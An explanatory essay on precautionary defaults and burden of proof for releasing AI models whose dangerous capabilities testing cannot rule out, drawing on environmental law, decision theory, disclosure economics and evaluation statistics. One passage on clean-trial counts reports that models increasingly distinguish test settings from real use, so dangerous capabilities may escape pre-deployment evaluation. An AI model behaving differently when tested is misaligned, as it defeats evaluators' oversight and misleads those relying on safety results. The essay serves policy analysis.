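# Presuming the worst about AI systems that cannot be verified: the precautionary default in deployment decisions

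## What it means to presume the worst about an AI system

A precautionary default is a rule under which a regulator or developer treats an AI system as dangerous until evidence shows that it is not. The need for such a rule usually arises when a company has trained a model and wants to sell it. Suppose its staff have tested whether the model could help someone with no training in biology make a biological weapon, and it did well at some steps and badly at others. Someone has to decide whether to release the model, even though nobody on the team can say with much confidence how those scores would carry over to a real attempt.

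The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing had failed to rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Such a system is *unverifiable*, meaning that the available tests can neither establish nor rule out the relevant danger.

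The company can start from either of two defaults. Under a permissive default, it releases the model unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous. Under a precautionary default, it withholds the model, or restricts who may use it and for what, unless somebody shows that it is safe enough. The choice matters mainly when the evidence is inconclusive, since a proven danger counts against release under either default. Lawyers use the term "burden of proof" for the duty to produce the deciding evidence and to lose if it is missing. The precautionary default shifts this burden from whoever suspects harm to whoever wants to release the model.

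Postponing a deployment decision is itself a choice. While a company runs three more months of tests, the model is either withheld or in use. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a guide to handling uncertain risks to health and the environment, treats a decision to do nothing as one possible response to a suspected danger. A developer with no written rule therefore still has a default, which outsiders can infer from how it handles models whose safety is in doubt. Either default has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to harm.

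### Three statements of the precautionary principle

The debate over these defaults is older than AI and comes largely from environmental law. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) traces the principle back at least to German legislation of the 1970s. It describes the principle's basic message as being that people should sometimes act against a possible hazard before there is enough evidence to treat the hazard as scientific fact. There is little agreement beyond that. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* mentions academic work that counted at least 19 definitions. Three texts come up repeatedly, and they differ most on who has to prove what.

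Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle does not address the burden of proof. It rules out only one argument for inaction, so a government can still argue that the measures cost too much or that the damage would be minor. By analogy, an AI developer could not defend an unrestricted release on the ground that nobody has proved the danger, but it could argue that the proposed safeguards are expensive and achieve little.

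In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), has no legal force but goes much further than the Rio Declaration. They agreed that precautionary measures should follow when an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. They added that the burden of proof should fall on an activity's proponent and not on the public. The developer is the proponent of an AI model, so under this rule an inconclusive test counts against release.

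The European Commission's 2000 communication describes both defaults, which depend on the type of product. European law requires approval before sale for drugs, pesticides and food additives. This reverses the burden of proof, because legislators treat these substances as hazardous until the manufacturer does the scientific work to show otherwise. While the risk to health is too uncertain to evaluate, legislators may not authorise their use except, in rare cases, for tests. For other products, a user, a consumer association or a public authority may have to show the danger. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's summary of the communication, this is the position in most cases. Authorities may shift the burden to the producer in a particular case, but the Commission declined to make that a general rule.

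Which group a frontier AI model belongs to depends partly on law and partly, for now, on company policy. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk-management initiatives remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to make some practices legally required. Where there is no legal requirement, the developer chooses the default for its own product.

Commentators usually call the Rio wording a weak version of the principle and the Wingspread wording a strong one. Sandin and colleagues regard these labels as unfortunate because the two versions differ in kind. They call Rio's version argumentative, since it restricts the arguments people may use in a debate, and versions such as Wingspread's prescriptive, since they require action. Even if the Rio principle were extended from serious damage to any damage, it would still not require anyone to act. A rule that holds back unverifiable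 AI systems is prescriptive and places the burden on the developer, so it counts as strong whichever way one distinguishes strong versions from weak ones.

Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, the proponent of an activity has to prove that it is safe to some set standard, and most of the practical argument is about that standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists as a common misconception that the proof must be completely certain. Without a set standard, a strong version faces an objection that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed: every option carries some risk, so the principle forbids them all, including inaction.

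### Taking one version apart

Sandin and colleagues argue that most prescriptive versions of the precautionary principle fit a single pattern: if there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. Hausken (2018), in *Formalizing the Precautionary Principle*, labels the pattern's four parts threat, uncertainty, action and command. The pattern helps show what a given version leaves open, because a usable version must specify which hazards it covers, how much evidence triggers it, which measures it refers to, and how binding those measures are.

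The Wingspread statement leaves most of this open. The *threat* is any harm to human health or the environment. Unlike in Rio, the harm need not be serious or irreversible, so a mild rash would qualify as well as an epidemic. On *uncertainty*, the participants said that full proof of cause and effect is unnecessary, but not how much suspicion is enough. Sandin and colleagues found the same gap in most formulations. They cite Sweden's 1985 chemicals legislation, which requires a "reasonable scientific foundation", as a rare exception. The *action* is "precautionary measures", which could mean anything from a warning label to a total ban, and the participants asked that any decision also consider the alternatives, including no action. The *command* is a "should", which is stronger than permission but weaker than a legal duty.

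The four parts do not cover the sentence on the burden of proof. They describe how a duty to act arises, whereas the burden of proof concerns how the proponent is released from that duty. This omission is serious for AI, because a developer with a finished model most wants to know what it would have to show, and to whom, before it could sell the model without restrictions.

### Thresholds and ruling out

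Some AI developers have tried to decide on precautions in advance. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025, which describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. A central part of this planning is the capability threshold, a preset level of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. These include filters on the model's answers, monitoring of users, limits on access and protection of the model against theft.

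The OECD distinguishes a hazard, which is a source of potential harm, from a risk, which also accounts for how likely and how large the harm is. The likelihood depends partly on exposure, meaning whether the hazard reaches anyone it could hurt. In these terms, a dangerous capability is a hazard, and most safeguards limit exposure. A model could be well above a capability threshold and still pose little risk if only a few vetted laboratories could use it and nobody could steal it.

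The developer has to know whether its model is above or below the threshold to know which safeguards apply, and the two answers require very different amounts of evidence. One good demonstration can be enough to detect a danger, such as a model guiding a novice through a difficult laboratory step in a fair trial. Ruling out a danger requires enough confidence that the model is below the threshold, and a run of failures is weaker evidence of that than one might expect.

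Suppose evaluators set a model the same task 20 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^20, which stays above 5 percent for every *p* up to about 14 percent. At the customary 95 percent confidence level, the evaluators have therefore ruled out only success rates above about 14 percent. A model that succeeds one time in ten could easily have produced the same record. Lowering the limit to about 1 percent would take some 300 failures without a success. Even then, the evaluators would be assuming that the task fairly represents the real danger and that the model performed as well as it could. The second assumption has become harder to make. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

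The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that researchers in ordinary science start from the hypothesis that no connection exists and guard mainly against false positives, or reporting a connection that isn't there. If AI evaluators do the same, they start from the hypothesis that the model is harmless. A small or clumsy test will seldom overturn that hypothesis, so poor testing favours the developer. If evaluators must instead rule the danger out, they start from the hypothesis that the model lies above the threshold, and the same poor test, with the same data, leaves the restrictions in place.

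### Risk and uncertainty

For some decisions, a decision-maker needs no default and can weigh the expected harm of a release against its expected benefit. This requires probabilities, and decision theorists distinguish situations by whether probabilities are available. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people decide under *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and can assign a probability to each. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but have no probabilities, or only partial and imprecise ones. Under *ignorance*, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

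A hypothetical release shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that selling a model now would bring $20 million more in benefits than holding it back, and that the misuse its makers fear would cost $50 billion. If the probability of that misuse is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 million and the release looks worthwhile. At 1 in 2,500, the expected loss equals the benefit. Now suppose that well-informed people place the probability anywhere between one in a million and one in a hundred. The expected loss then lies between $50,000 and $500 million, so the calculation can support either decision, depending on which probability is chosen.

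Release decisions about unverifiable systems mostly resemble the second case. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but no comparable record exists for novices who attempt biological weapons with the help of an AI model. The uncertainty is not total, since evaluators generally have some sense that one model is more worrying than another, but that sense is too vague for calculating an expected loss in money. The encyclopedia places many of the problems for which people invoke precaution in this middle ground. Systems that act on their own probably involve some ignorance as well, since nobody has a complete list of the ways they might fail.

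### The default in one sentence

Toxicologists have long used defaults for decisions of this sort. To set an acceptable dose for humans, they commonly take a dose that proved acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by 100, so 50 milligrams becomes half a milligram. The factor of 100 is an assumption they use until they have better information, not a claim that people are a hundred times as sensitive as the animals. The precautionary default for AI is likewise an assumption to act on, so a developer can treat a model as dangerous without believing that it is, or even while believing that it is safe.

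For an AI system, the default takes this form: *if test T cannot exclude harm H, act as if H were possible at level L until evidence E arrives.* The decision-maker has to choose what each letter stands for. H is the threat. T is the test, or set of tests, whose failure to exclude H creates the uncertainty. L is the level of capability that the decision-maker assumes the system has reached. It determines the action, because a system that can help a novice copy a known pathogen calls for lighter safeguards than one that can help an expert design a new one. The word "act" is the command. E is the evidence that releases the developer from the duty, which the four-part pattern did not include. Anthropic has used a rule of this type, acting as though a model had passed a threshold when its tests could not rule that out.

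A decision-maker who picks the most alarming harm, the most demanding test and the highest level of capability all at once is combining worst-case assumptions, perhaps without noticing. In an annex to its communication, the European Commission accepts that a cautious assessor may adopt the worst-case hypothesis when data are inadequate, but warns that combining several such hypotheses will exaggerate the real risk. If three assumptions are each ten times too pessimistic, multiplying them gives an estimate a thousand times too high.

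In the biological case of 2025, T might be the developer's tests before deployment, and H an attack by someone who could not have made the weapon unaided. L would be meaningful help to novices, which calls for filters and closer monitoring but perhaps not for withholding the model. E could be a controlled trial in which novices who use the model do no better at the critical laboratory steps than novices who use a search engine, with enough participants to rule out a difference that matters.

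## Why a regulator might shift the burden of proof

In Europe most products can go on sale before their makers have proved them safe. A regulator who wants that proof from AI developers should therefore explain what makes AI different. One possible reason is that releasing a dangerous system does far more harm than withholding a harmless one. Another is that, when nobody has usable probabilities, it can be sensible to compare options by their worst outcomes. A regulator may also shift the burden because the developer can find out more easily than anyone else whether the danger is real. These reasons depend on different facts, so one may apply to an AI system when the others do not.

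### Unequal errors

Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a model instead of holding it back, *L* the loss if the feared harm occurs, and *p* the chance that release leads to that harm. On average, release is worth it only if

*p* × *L* < *B*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / *L*.

The break-even probability is *B* / *L*. If release would bring $10 billion in benefits and the harm would cost $10 trillion, a loss on the scale of a severe pandemic, the break-even probability is 0.1 percent.

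Suppose the developer's tests show only that *p* is below 1 percent. The expected loss could still be as high as $100 billion, ten times the benefit, so the tests are not enough to justify deployment. They would have to show that *p* is below 0.1 percent. Even if every test run were an independent and fair sample of the danger, this would take about 3,000 runs without a success, compared with 300 for a limit of 1 percent. Real tests measure *p* less directly, because it also depends on how many people attempt the harm and what else could stop them.

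The same tests do not show that the model is dangerous, since the true value of *p* might be one in a million. The regulator still has to decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Wrongly withholding the model costs $10 billion and wrongly releasing it costs about a thousand times as much, which is a reason to decide against the developer. If the possible loss were only $20 billion, the break-even probability would be 50 percent and the 1 percent limit would be more than low enough to justify release. Uncertainty therefore justifies shifting the burden only when the possible loss is also very large compared with the benefit.

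Some historical evidence suggests that regulators make the more harmful error of acting too late more often than they act too early. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel found that slow responses to early warnings about health and the environment had frequently led to serious and lasting harm. In many supposed cases of excessive precaution, he found that the authorities had not regulated at all, and in most of the others the restrictions were narrow and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Steel argues that delay is more likely when an influential party stands to gain soon and the harm is uncertain or far off. These conditions fit a commercial AI release fairly well, although his cases come from other industries.

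A critic could accept the break-even formula and still see no need for a presumption, because the regulator could estimate *p* instead. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik imagines two new pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study. The results suggest that pesticide A very probably causes cancer but show no such sign for pesticide B. A regulator who assumes the worst about both would put as much effort into restricting B as into restricting A. Tomasik would instead assign A a 90 percent chance of being carcinogenic and B a 40 percent chance, even if these numbers are rough.

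This is a good objection when the estimates are meaningful. But for an unverifiable system, informed estimates of *p* may lie on both sides of the break-even point. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating such situations as if their odds were as well known as a casino's. Tomasik is also less permissive than the pesticide example suggests. He thinks expected-value reasoning supports great caution about unprecedented technologies, because people could enjoy the benefits of a successful one for a very long time and would lose little by starting late.

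The argument from unequal errors depends on the figures for *B* and *L*. If the model would also speed up vaccine research and the benefit were $1 trillion, the break-even probability would rise to 10 percent, and a test that limits *p* to 1 percent would be enough to justify release. But a regulator who is free to assume any loss can block any model. A loss of $10 quadrillion would lower the break-even probability to one in a million, and no realistic test could show that *p* is that low. The regulator should also count only the harm that release adds, because withholding a model prevents very little if an equally capable one is already free to download.

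### Irreversible choices

The formula treats release as a one-time decision. In practice a regulator can often decide again a year later, as long as the first decision has not closed off the alternatives. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed, for natural environments, that keeping the alternatives open has a value of its own, which an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

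Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley to make a reservoir. The reservoir is worth $60 million if work starts now and $50 million if it starts next year. As wilderness, the valley is worth either $100 million or nothing, and biologists put the chance of the higher figure at 40 percent. Preserving the valley permanently is worth $40 million on average, so it seems the government should start work now.

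But suppose a survey will establish the valley's value within the year. If the government waits for it, it has a 40 percent chance of keeping a valley worth $100 million and a 60 percent chance of building a reservoir worth $50 million. Waiting is therefore worth $70 million on average, which makes it the best option.

Without a survey, a government that waited would learn nothing and build the same reservoir a year late, for $50 million. The survey adds $20 million to the value of waiting. Economists call this amount *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The result does not depend on caution, because the government in the example has no particular dislike of risk.

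Quasi-option value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, at least one option is irreversible, and the decision-maker has a chance to learn more. AI releases differ in how reversible they are. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model, cannot recall the copies. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, it can withdraw the model within hours, though it cannot undo what users have already learned from it. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for publishing weights than for selling access.

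The option-value argument for delay depends on learning something in the meantime, which is difficult when a system can't be verified. If evaluators have no better test on the way, waiting a year gives up a year of benefits and teaches them nothing. A regulator who relies on this argument should be able to say what the delay will reveal and roughly when. Sometimes the most useful information comes from limited use. The encyclopedia describes a proposal by the economist Alan Randall, who wants precautionary measures both to protect people and to produce evidence about the threat. Giving a few vetted users access to the system could do both.

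Delay can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD points out that irreversibility may affect the costs of a policy as well as its benefits, citing fishing fleets, which are expensive to build and have only one use. A more serious example for AI would be a patient who dies while a useful medical model remains unreleased. A regulator has to count such deaths against waiting.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

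The arguments so far depend on at least a rough estimate of *p*. A decision-maker can do without one by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With the earlier figures, releasing the model brings $10 billion if all goes well and a net loss of $9.99 trillion if it doesn't. Withholding it brings zero in both cases, which is better than the worst outcome of release, so maximin favours withholding whatever the value of *p*.

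The main objection to maximin is that it ignores probability. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One job is dull, badly paid and in New York, and the other is excellent but requires a flight to Chicago the next day. Because the plane could crash, maximin favours the New York job, however safe flying is and however much better the other job would be. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street. Harsanyi argues that maximin violates a continuity requirement, because a very unlikely event can determine the whole decision no matter how small its probability becomes.

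His target was the philosopher John Rawls, who had imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Rawls thought they would use maximin, but he did not recommend it for most decisions. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) lists four features that made this choice special. There are two well-defined alternatives. The people choosing cannot tell how likely they are to end up at the bottom. The worst position would be acceptable under one alternative and intolerable under the other. They cannot change their minds.

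The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted Rawls's reasoning to environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He accepts maximin only when four conditions hold:

- The decision-makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very unreliable ones.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
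- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Harsanyi's job seeker example does not meet the first two conditions. Accident records give a good estimate of the danger of flying, and the better job matters a great deal to the job seeker. Gardiner can therefore agree that the job seeker should take the plane.

Harsanyi replies to this kind of defence that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where maximising expected utility would do as well or nearly as well. Where the two rules differ substantially, he thinks maximin is always at fault. If he is right, Gardiner's conditions only identify cases where nobody needs maximin. But calculating expected utility requires a probability, and under the first condition nobody has a reliable one. Harsanyi would use a subjective probability instead. Two regulators with the same test results could then choose 0.05 percent and 0.2 percent,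 and one would release the model while the other withheld it.

Rawls replied to Harsanyi in 1974 that maximin was for large-scale questions, not for a doctor choosing between patients. Harsanyi answered that a whole country also has to decide whether its health service should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to those who are most hopelessly ill. He seems right, so an AI regulator cannot defend maximin merely by saying that its decisions affect many people. But Harsanyi also allowed that maximin could serve as an approximation in practical work such as designing taxes, because it requires less detailed information. That concession may be enough for a regulator, which needs a workable rule for releases rather than a foundation for morality.

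Gardiner's second condition is the hardest to apply. Cass Sunstein argued that it limits the principle to trivial cases, since serious precautions are usually expensive. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, replies that the price in dollars may be a poor guide to how much people should care. If waiting two more years for additional luxury goods would rule out a climate catastrophe and guarantee everyone a decent life, the sacrifice might be unimportant even if the goods were worth an enormous sum. For AI, whether the condition is met depends largely on what the model is for. Few people would care greatly if a better tool for writing advertisements were released slightly later, but more would care about a delay to a model that finds treatments for disease. The condition is also easier to meet if the cautious option is a restricted release that keeps most of the benefits.

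Steigleder and colleagues doubt that Rawls's reasoning transfers to real policy. Climate policy has no single decision-maker, its alternatives are poorly defined, and a country with strict rules may simply drive polluting industries abroad. A regulator ruling on one AI model has a clearer choice, but strict rules could still move the danger abroad. If a foreign competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model, catastrophe is possible whether the regulator's model is released or withheld, and maximin gives little reason to prefer either option. *There is no core to precaution* questions Gardiner's project more broadly, arguing that no single decision rule captures what people mean by precaution and that a collection of practices from navigation matches their intuitions better.

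A decision-maker who finds maximin too extreme could use minimax regret, which the encyclopedia also discusses. This rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's outcome and the best outcome available in the same circumstances. If the benefit is $10 billion and the possible loss is $15 billion, wrongly withholding the model means a regret of $10 billion, and wrongly releasing it means a regret of $5 billion, the loss minus the benefit. Minimax regret therefore leads to release, while maximin still leads to withholding. Once the loss is more than twice the benefit, both rules lead to withholding, though neither uses probabilities.

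Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, takes probability into account but gives bad outcomes extra weight. On her account, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. Someone who maximises expected utility uses the probability itself. A risk-avoidant person uses something smaller, such as its square. In the release example, the worst outcome is *B* − *L*, and avoiding the harm is an improvement of *L* with probability 1 − *p*. If dollars measure utility, release has the value

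*B* − *L* + (1 − *p*)² × *L*,

which is positive only if *p* is below about 0.05 percent. Squaring the probability has halved the break-even point, whereas maximin would reduce it to zero. A large enough benefit could still justify release.

Buchak also argues that when deciding for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, one should presume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. A regulator who decides for millions of strangers is in this position. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that such aversion to risk supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. If that is right, some extra caution would remain justified even if evaluators learned to estimate *p* well.

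### Getting the developer to test and disclose

A regulator's choice of default also affects how much evidence exists, a point the encyclopedia takes from the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may deliberately avoid looking for problems, since anything it finds could be used against it. A maker that has to show its product is safe has a reason to look for them. An AI developer can usually investigate more easily than outsiders can, because it has the model's weights, the training records and the people who built the system.

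Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where a seller knows more about its product than buyers do. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers may voluntarily reveal everything they know if they can prove it and buyers are suspicious of silence. This result is known as unraveling.

Suppose four AI developers have each tested their model privately and can prove the result at no cost. They may keep their results secret but cannot fake them. Before release, each developer must pay a deposit equal to the expected harm from its model, which is $10 million, $20 million, $30 million or $40 million. The regulator first charges silent developers the average, $25 million. The two with the safest models disclose their results and pay less. The average for the remaining two is $35 million, so the regulator raises the charge to that amount, and the developer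 with the $30 million model discloses as well. The regulator now knows that the last silent developer has the $40 million model.

A regulator that presumes the worst gets the same result in one step. It charges every silent developer $40 million from the start, so the three with better models disclose. The fourth pays the same whether or not it discloses. No developer overpays, because the presumption still applies only to the one whose model is in fact the worst.

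The law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner described a legal counterpart in 1989. When a contract does not cover some question, courts fill the gap with a default rule, often the one most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner pointed out that courts sometimes do better with a *penalty default*, a rule that at least one party dislikes enough to raise the matter beforehand. One of their examples is the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*. A carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court did not make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because such losses were not an ordinary or foreseeable result of the delay. Customers who would lose unusually large sums from a delay therefore have a reason to say so in advance, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care.

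The precautionary default can work the same way. It subjects a developer to treatment the developer dislikes until the developer produces evidence of safety. This works as long as developers with safer models can show that their models are safer. Three common circumstances can prevent them from doing so.

The developer may not know the answer either. Suppose that in the deposit example each developer has only an even chance of having a test result. If the regulator charges silent developers according to their average expected harm, the charge settles at about $28 million, and developers with $30 million and $40 million models can hide among those without results. If the regulator presumes the worst instead, developers with results for $30 million models disclose them, but those without results pay $40 million for models that would warrant $25 million on average. The overcharge may be worthwhile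 if it persuades them to run a test, but when no adequate test exists, it makes development more expensive without producing any information.

For unverifiable systems, the most serious problem with the information argument is that the developer may not know whether the system is safe either. Developers can still know things the regulator doesn't, such as what the training data contained or which preliminary results worried their staff. The default may bring out that information even if it cannot produce a verdict. A regulator should therefore ask whether the developer is hiding the answer, could find it with more effort, or has no way to find it because nobody currently can. The information argument is strong in the first two cases and very weak in the last.

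Proof can also be expensive. If documenting a result costs $15 million and the charge for silence is $40 million, the developer with the $20 million model still discloses, since it pays $35 million in total. The developer with the $30 million model would pay $45 million to disclose, so it stays silent and pays $40 million, which is $10 million too much, and the regulator can no longer distinguish it from the worst developer. A fixed cost like this weighs more on small companies than on large ones. Some results are also dangerous to publish, such as a detailed account of how a model helped with a step towards a biological weapon, although a developer could show these to the regulator in confidence.

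Finally, developers can shape the evidence. Grossman and Milgrom's result assumes that a seller cannot misrepresent what it knows, but a developer that chooses its own tests can mislead without falsifying any results. If a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 65 percent chance of passing at least one, and the developer can report only that pass. Bearing the burden of proof gives the developer a reason to test, but also to choose lenient tests and stop when the results look good. A regulator can limit this by fixing the tests in advance and requiring developers to report every result.

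### When the arguments support the default

The arguments all support the precautionary default when four conditions hold. The possible loss is far greater than the benefit of an immediate release and would be hard to undo. The evidence does not settle whether *p* is above or below the break-even probability. Holding the system back leads to an outcome that people can accept. Finally, the developer can produce better evidence at a reasonable cost.

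Unless someone first gives a reason for suspicion, developers would have to rule out an endless list of imaginable harms. Arcuri suggests sharing the burden of proof. Those who want to restrict an activity would provide some evidence that it could cause serious or irreversible harm, and those who want to carry it out would then provide information about its safety.

The conditions do not always occur together, and the right response depends on which one is missing. If the possible loss is enormous but nobody can improve the evidence, a regulator may still hold the model back. However, it cannot justify the delay as waiting for information, so it has to defend what could become a permanent ban by the size of the danger alone. If the possible loss is modest but the developer could easily run a test, the regulator could require the developer to publish the results without delaying the release.

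The biological case of 2025 meets the conditions fairly well. An epidemic would cause very large, irreversible losses, and the developers' tests were inconclusive. A large developer could pay for a controlled trial with novices. Filters and monitoring would leave most customers with nearly everything they wanted from the model, so wrongly presuming the worst would do little harm.

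## Establishing that the tests can no longer settle the question

Every test leaves some doubt, so doubt alone cannot trigger the precautionary default. Otherwise the default would apply to every model, even those that passed excellent tests, and developers would gain nothing by testing. A regulator needs a way to tell whether a test leaves only ordinary doubt or can no longer settle the question.

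One workable criterion is whether the test could change the decision. Before seeing any results, the regulator asks whether it would allow release if the model got the most reassuring score that a harmless model could realistically get. If not, the test cannot rule out the danger, although a bad score could still reveal it. The tests can no longer settle the question when no test or combination of tests could justify release and nobody can fix the tests before the decision is due.

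### How much a pass proves

How much a pass should reassure a regulator depends on the test's detection power, the share of dangerous models it flags. Suppose the regulator thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and the test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. If the test flags 95 percent of the dangerous ones, 5 of them pass, along with 855 harmless ones. A model that passes therefore has a 5 in 860 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.6 percent.

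If the test flags only 10 percent of the dangerous models, 90 of them pass along with the same 855 harmless ones. The chance of danger after a pass is then 90 in 945, or about 9.5 percent, which is almost where the regulator started. In general, if π is the chance of danger before the test, *d* the detection power and *f* the false alarm rate, the chance of danger after a pass is

π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)].

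In the earlier example of a release worth $10 billion that might cause a loss of $10 trillion, the break-even chance of harm was 0.1 percent. Suppose releasing a dangerous model leads to that harm one time in ten. Before any testing, the chance of harm is 1 percent, which is too high. A pass on the strong test lowers it to about 0.06 percent, so release becomes worthwhile. A pass on the weak test lowers it only to about 0.95 percent. A test has failed for this decision if it doesn't flag at least a little over 91 percent of dangerous models, because a pass then can't justify release.

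The starting figure of 10 percent is open to challenge, because the default is meant for cases where nobody has usable probabilities. The required power depends on that figure. If the regulator starts at 30 percent, the test has to flag about 98 percent of dangerous models. But a regulator can judge what a test contributes without choosing a starting figure. A pass on the strong test divides the odds of danger by 19, because 95 percent of harmless models pass and only 5 percent of dangerous ones do. A pass on the weak test divides them by about 1.06. People with very different estimates of the danger can therefore agree that a pass on the weak test is almost no evidence of safety.

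Evaluators have to measure a test's detection power, which they can estimate by giving the test to systems or people known to have the ability, such as trained virologists in a test of laboratory knowledge. If the test flags 19 out of 20, its true power could still be as low as 78 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the power exceeds 91 percent, evaluators would need more than 30 known cases with no misses. They are unlikely to have that many dangerous models, and a virologist may fail a question for different reasons than a model does. A regulator will often have to treat detection power as unknown rather than assume it is high.

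### How many clean trials it takes

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for calculations like the earlier one about 20 failed attempts. If a model shows no dangerous success in *n* independent trials, its true success rate, *p*, is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. The rule comes from setting the chance of *n* clean trials, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

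Three hundred clean trials give an upper limit of 1 percent on the success rate of attempts to cause the harm. That may not be low enough if many people try, since a thousand attempts at that rate would produce about ten successes. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give one in a million as an example of how rare a harmful failure might have to be. They say that engineers typically aim for less than one failure in a billion uses for computer systems that control physical machinery. If each trial took an hour and a developer ran a thousand at a time, three million trials would take about four months and three billion would take more than 300 years.

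Engineers in these industries need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, as well as test results. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for current machine learning because its inner workings are opaque, but they still think testing can be sufficient for what they call everyday risks. A regulator should therefore work out the limit on risk it needs before asking for tests. It can reasonably tell a developer to run more trials if the limit is 1 percent, but more trials will probably not help if the limit is one in a million.

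The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, which repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each task in its main test six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's account of its measurements and methods, reports results for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If evaluators run 50 tasks six times each and see 300 failures, the rule puts the upper limit on the success rate at 1 percent. But if the outcome depends entirely on the task, they have only 50 independent observations, and the limit is 6 percent.

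### When a test runs out of hard tasks

If a patient can read the bottom line of an eye chart, the optician learns that the patient's sight is at least that good, but not how much better it is. Tests of AI models have the same limitation when a model passes every task. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains that a test needs some tasks that the model fails.

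METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, that point is hard to estimate from the data.

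In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with it, the results were generally within the earlier margins of error, which suggests that the test was working for those models. But the new set soon became too easy as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated. Only five of the set's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, Lee gives a 95 percent interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's estimate for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added that model to its chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

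Whether such a result counts as a failure depends on the threshold. If a rule requires stronger safeguards at 8 hours or more, the whole interval for Claude Mythos Preview is above the threshold and the test has settled the question. If the rule instead applies from 40 hours, about a working week, the model could be on either side. Any finding that a test has failed should therefore specify which threshold the test could not resolve.

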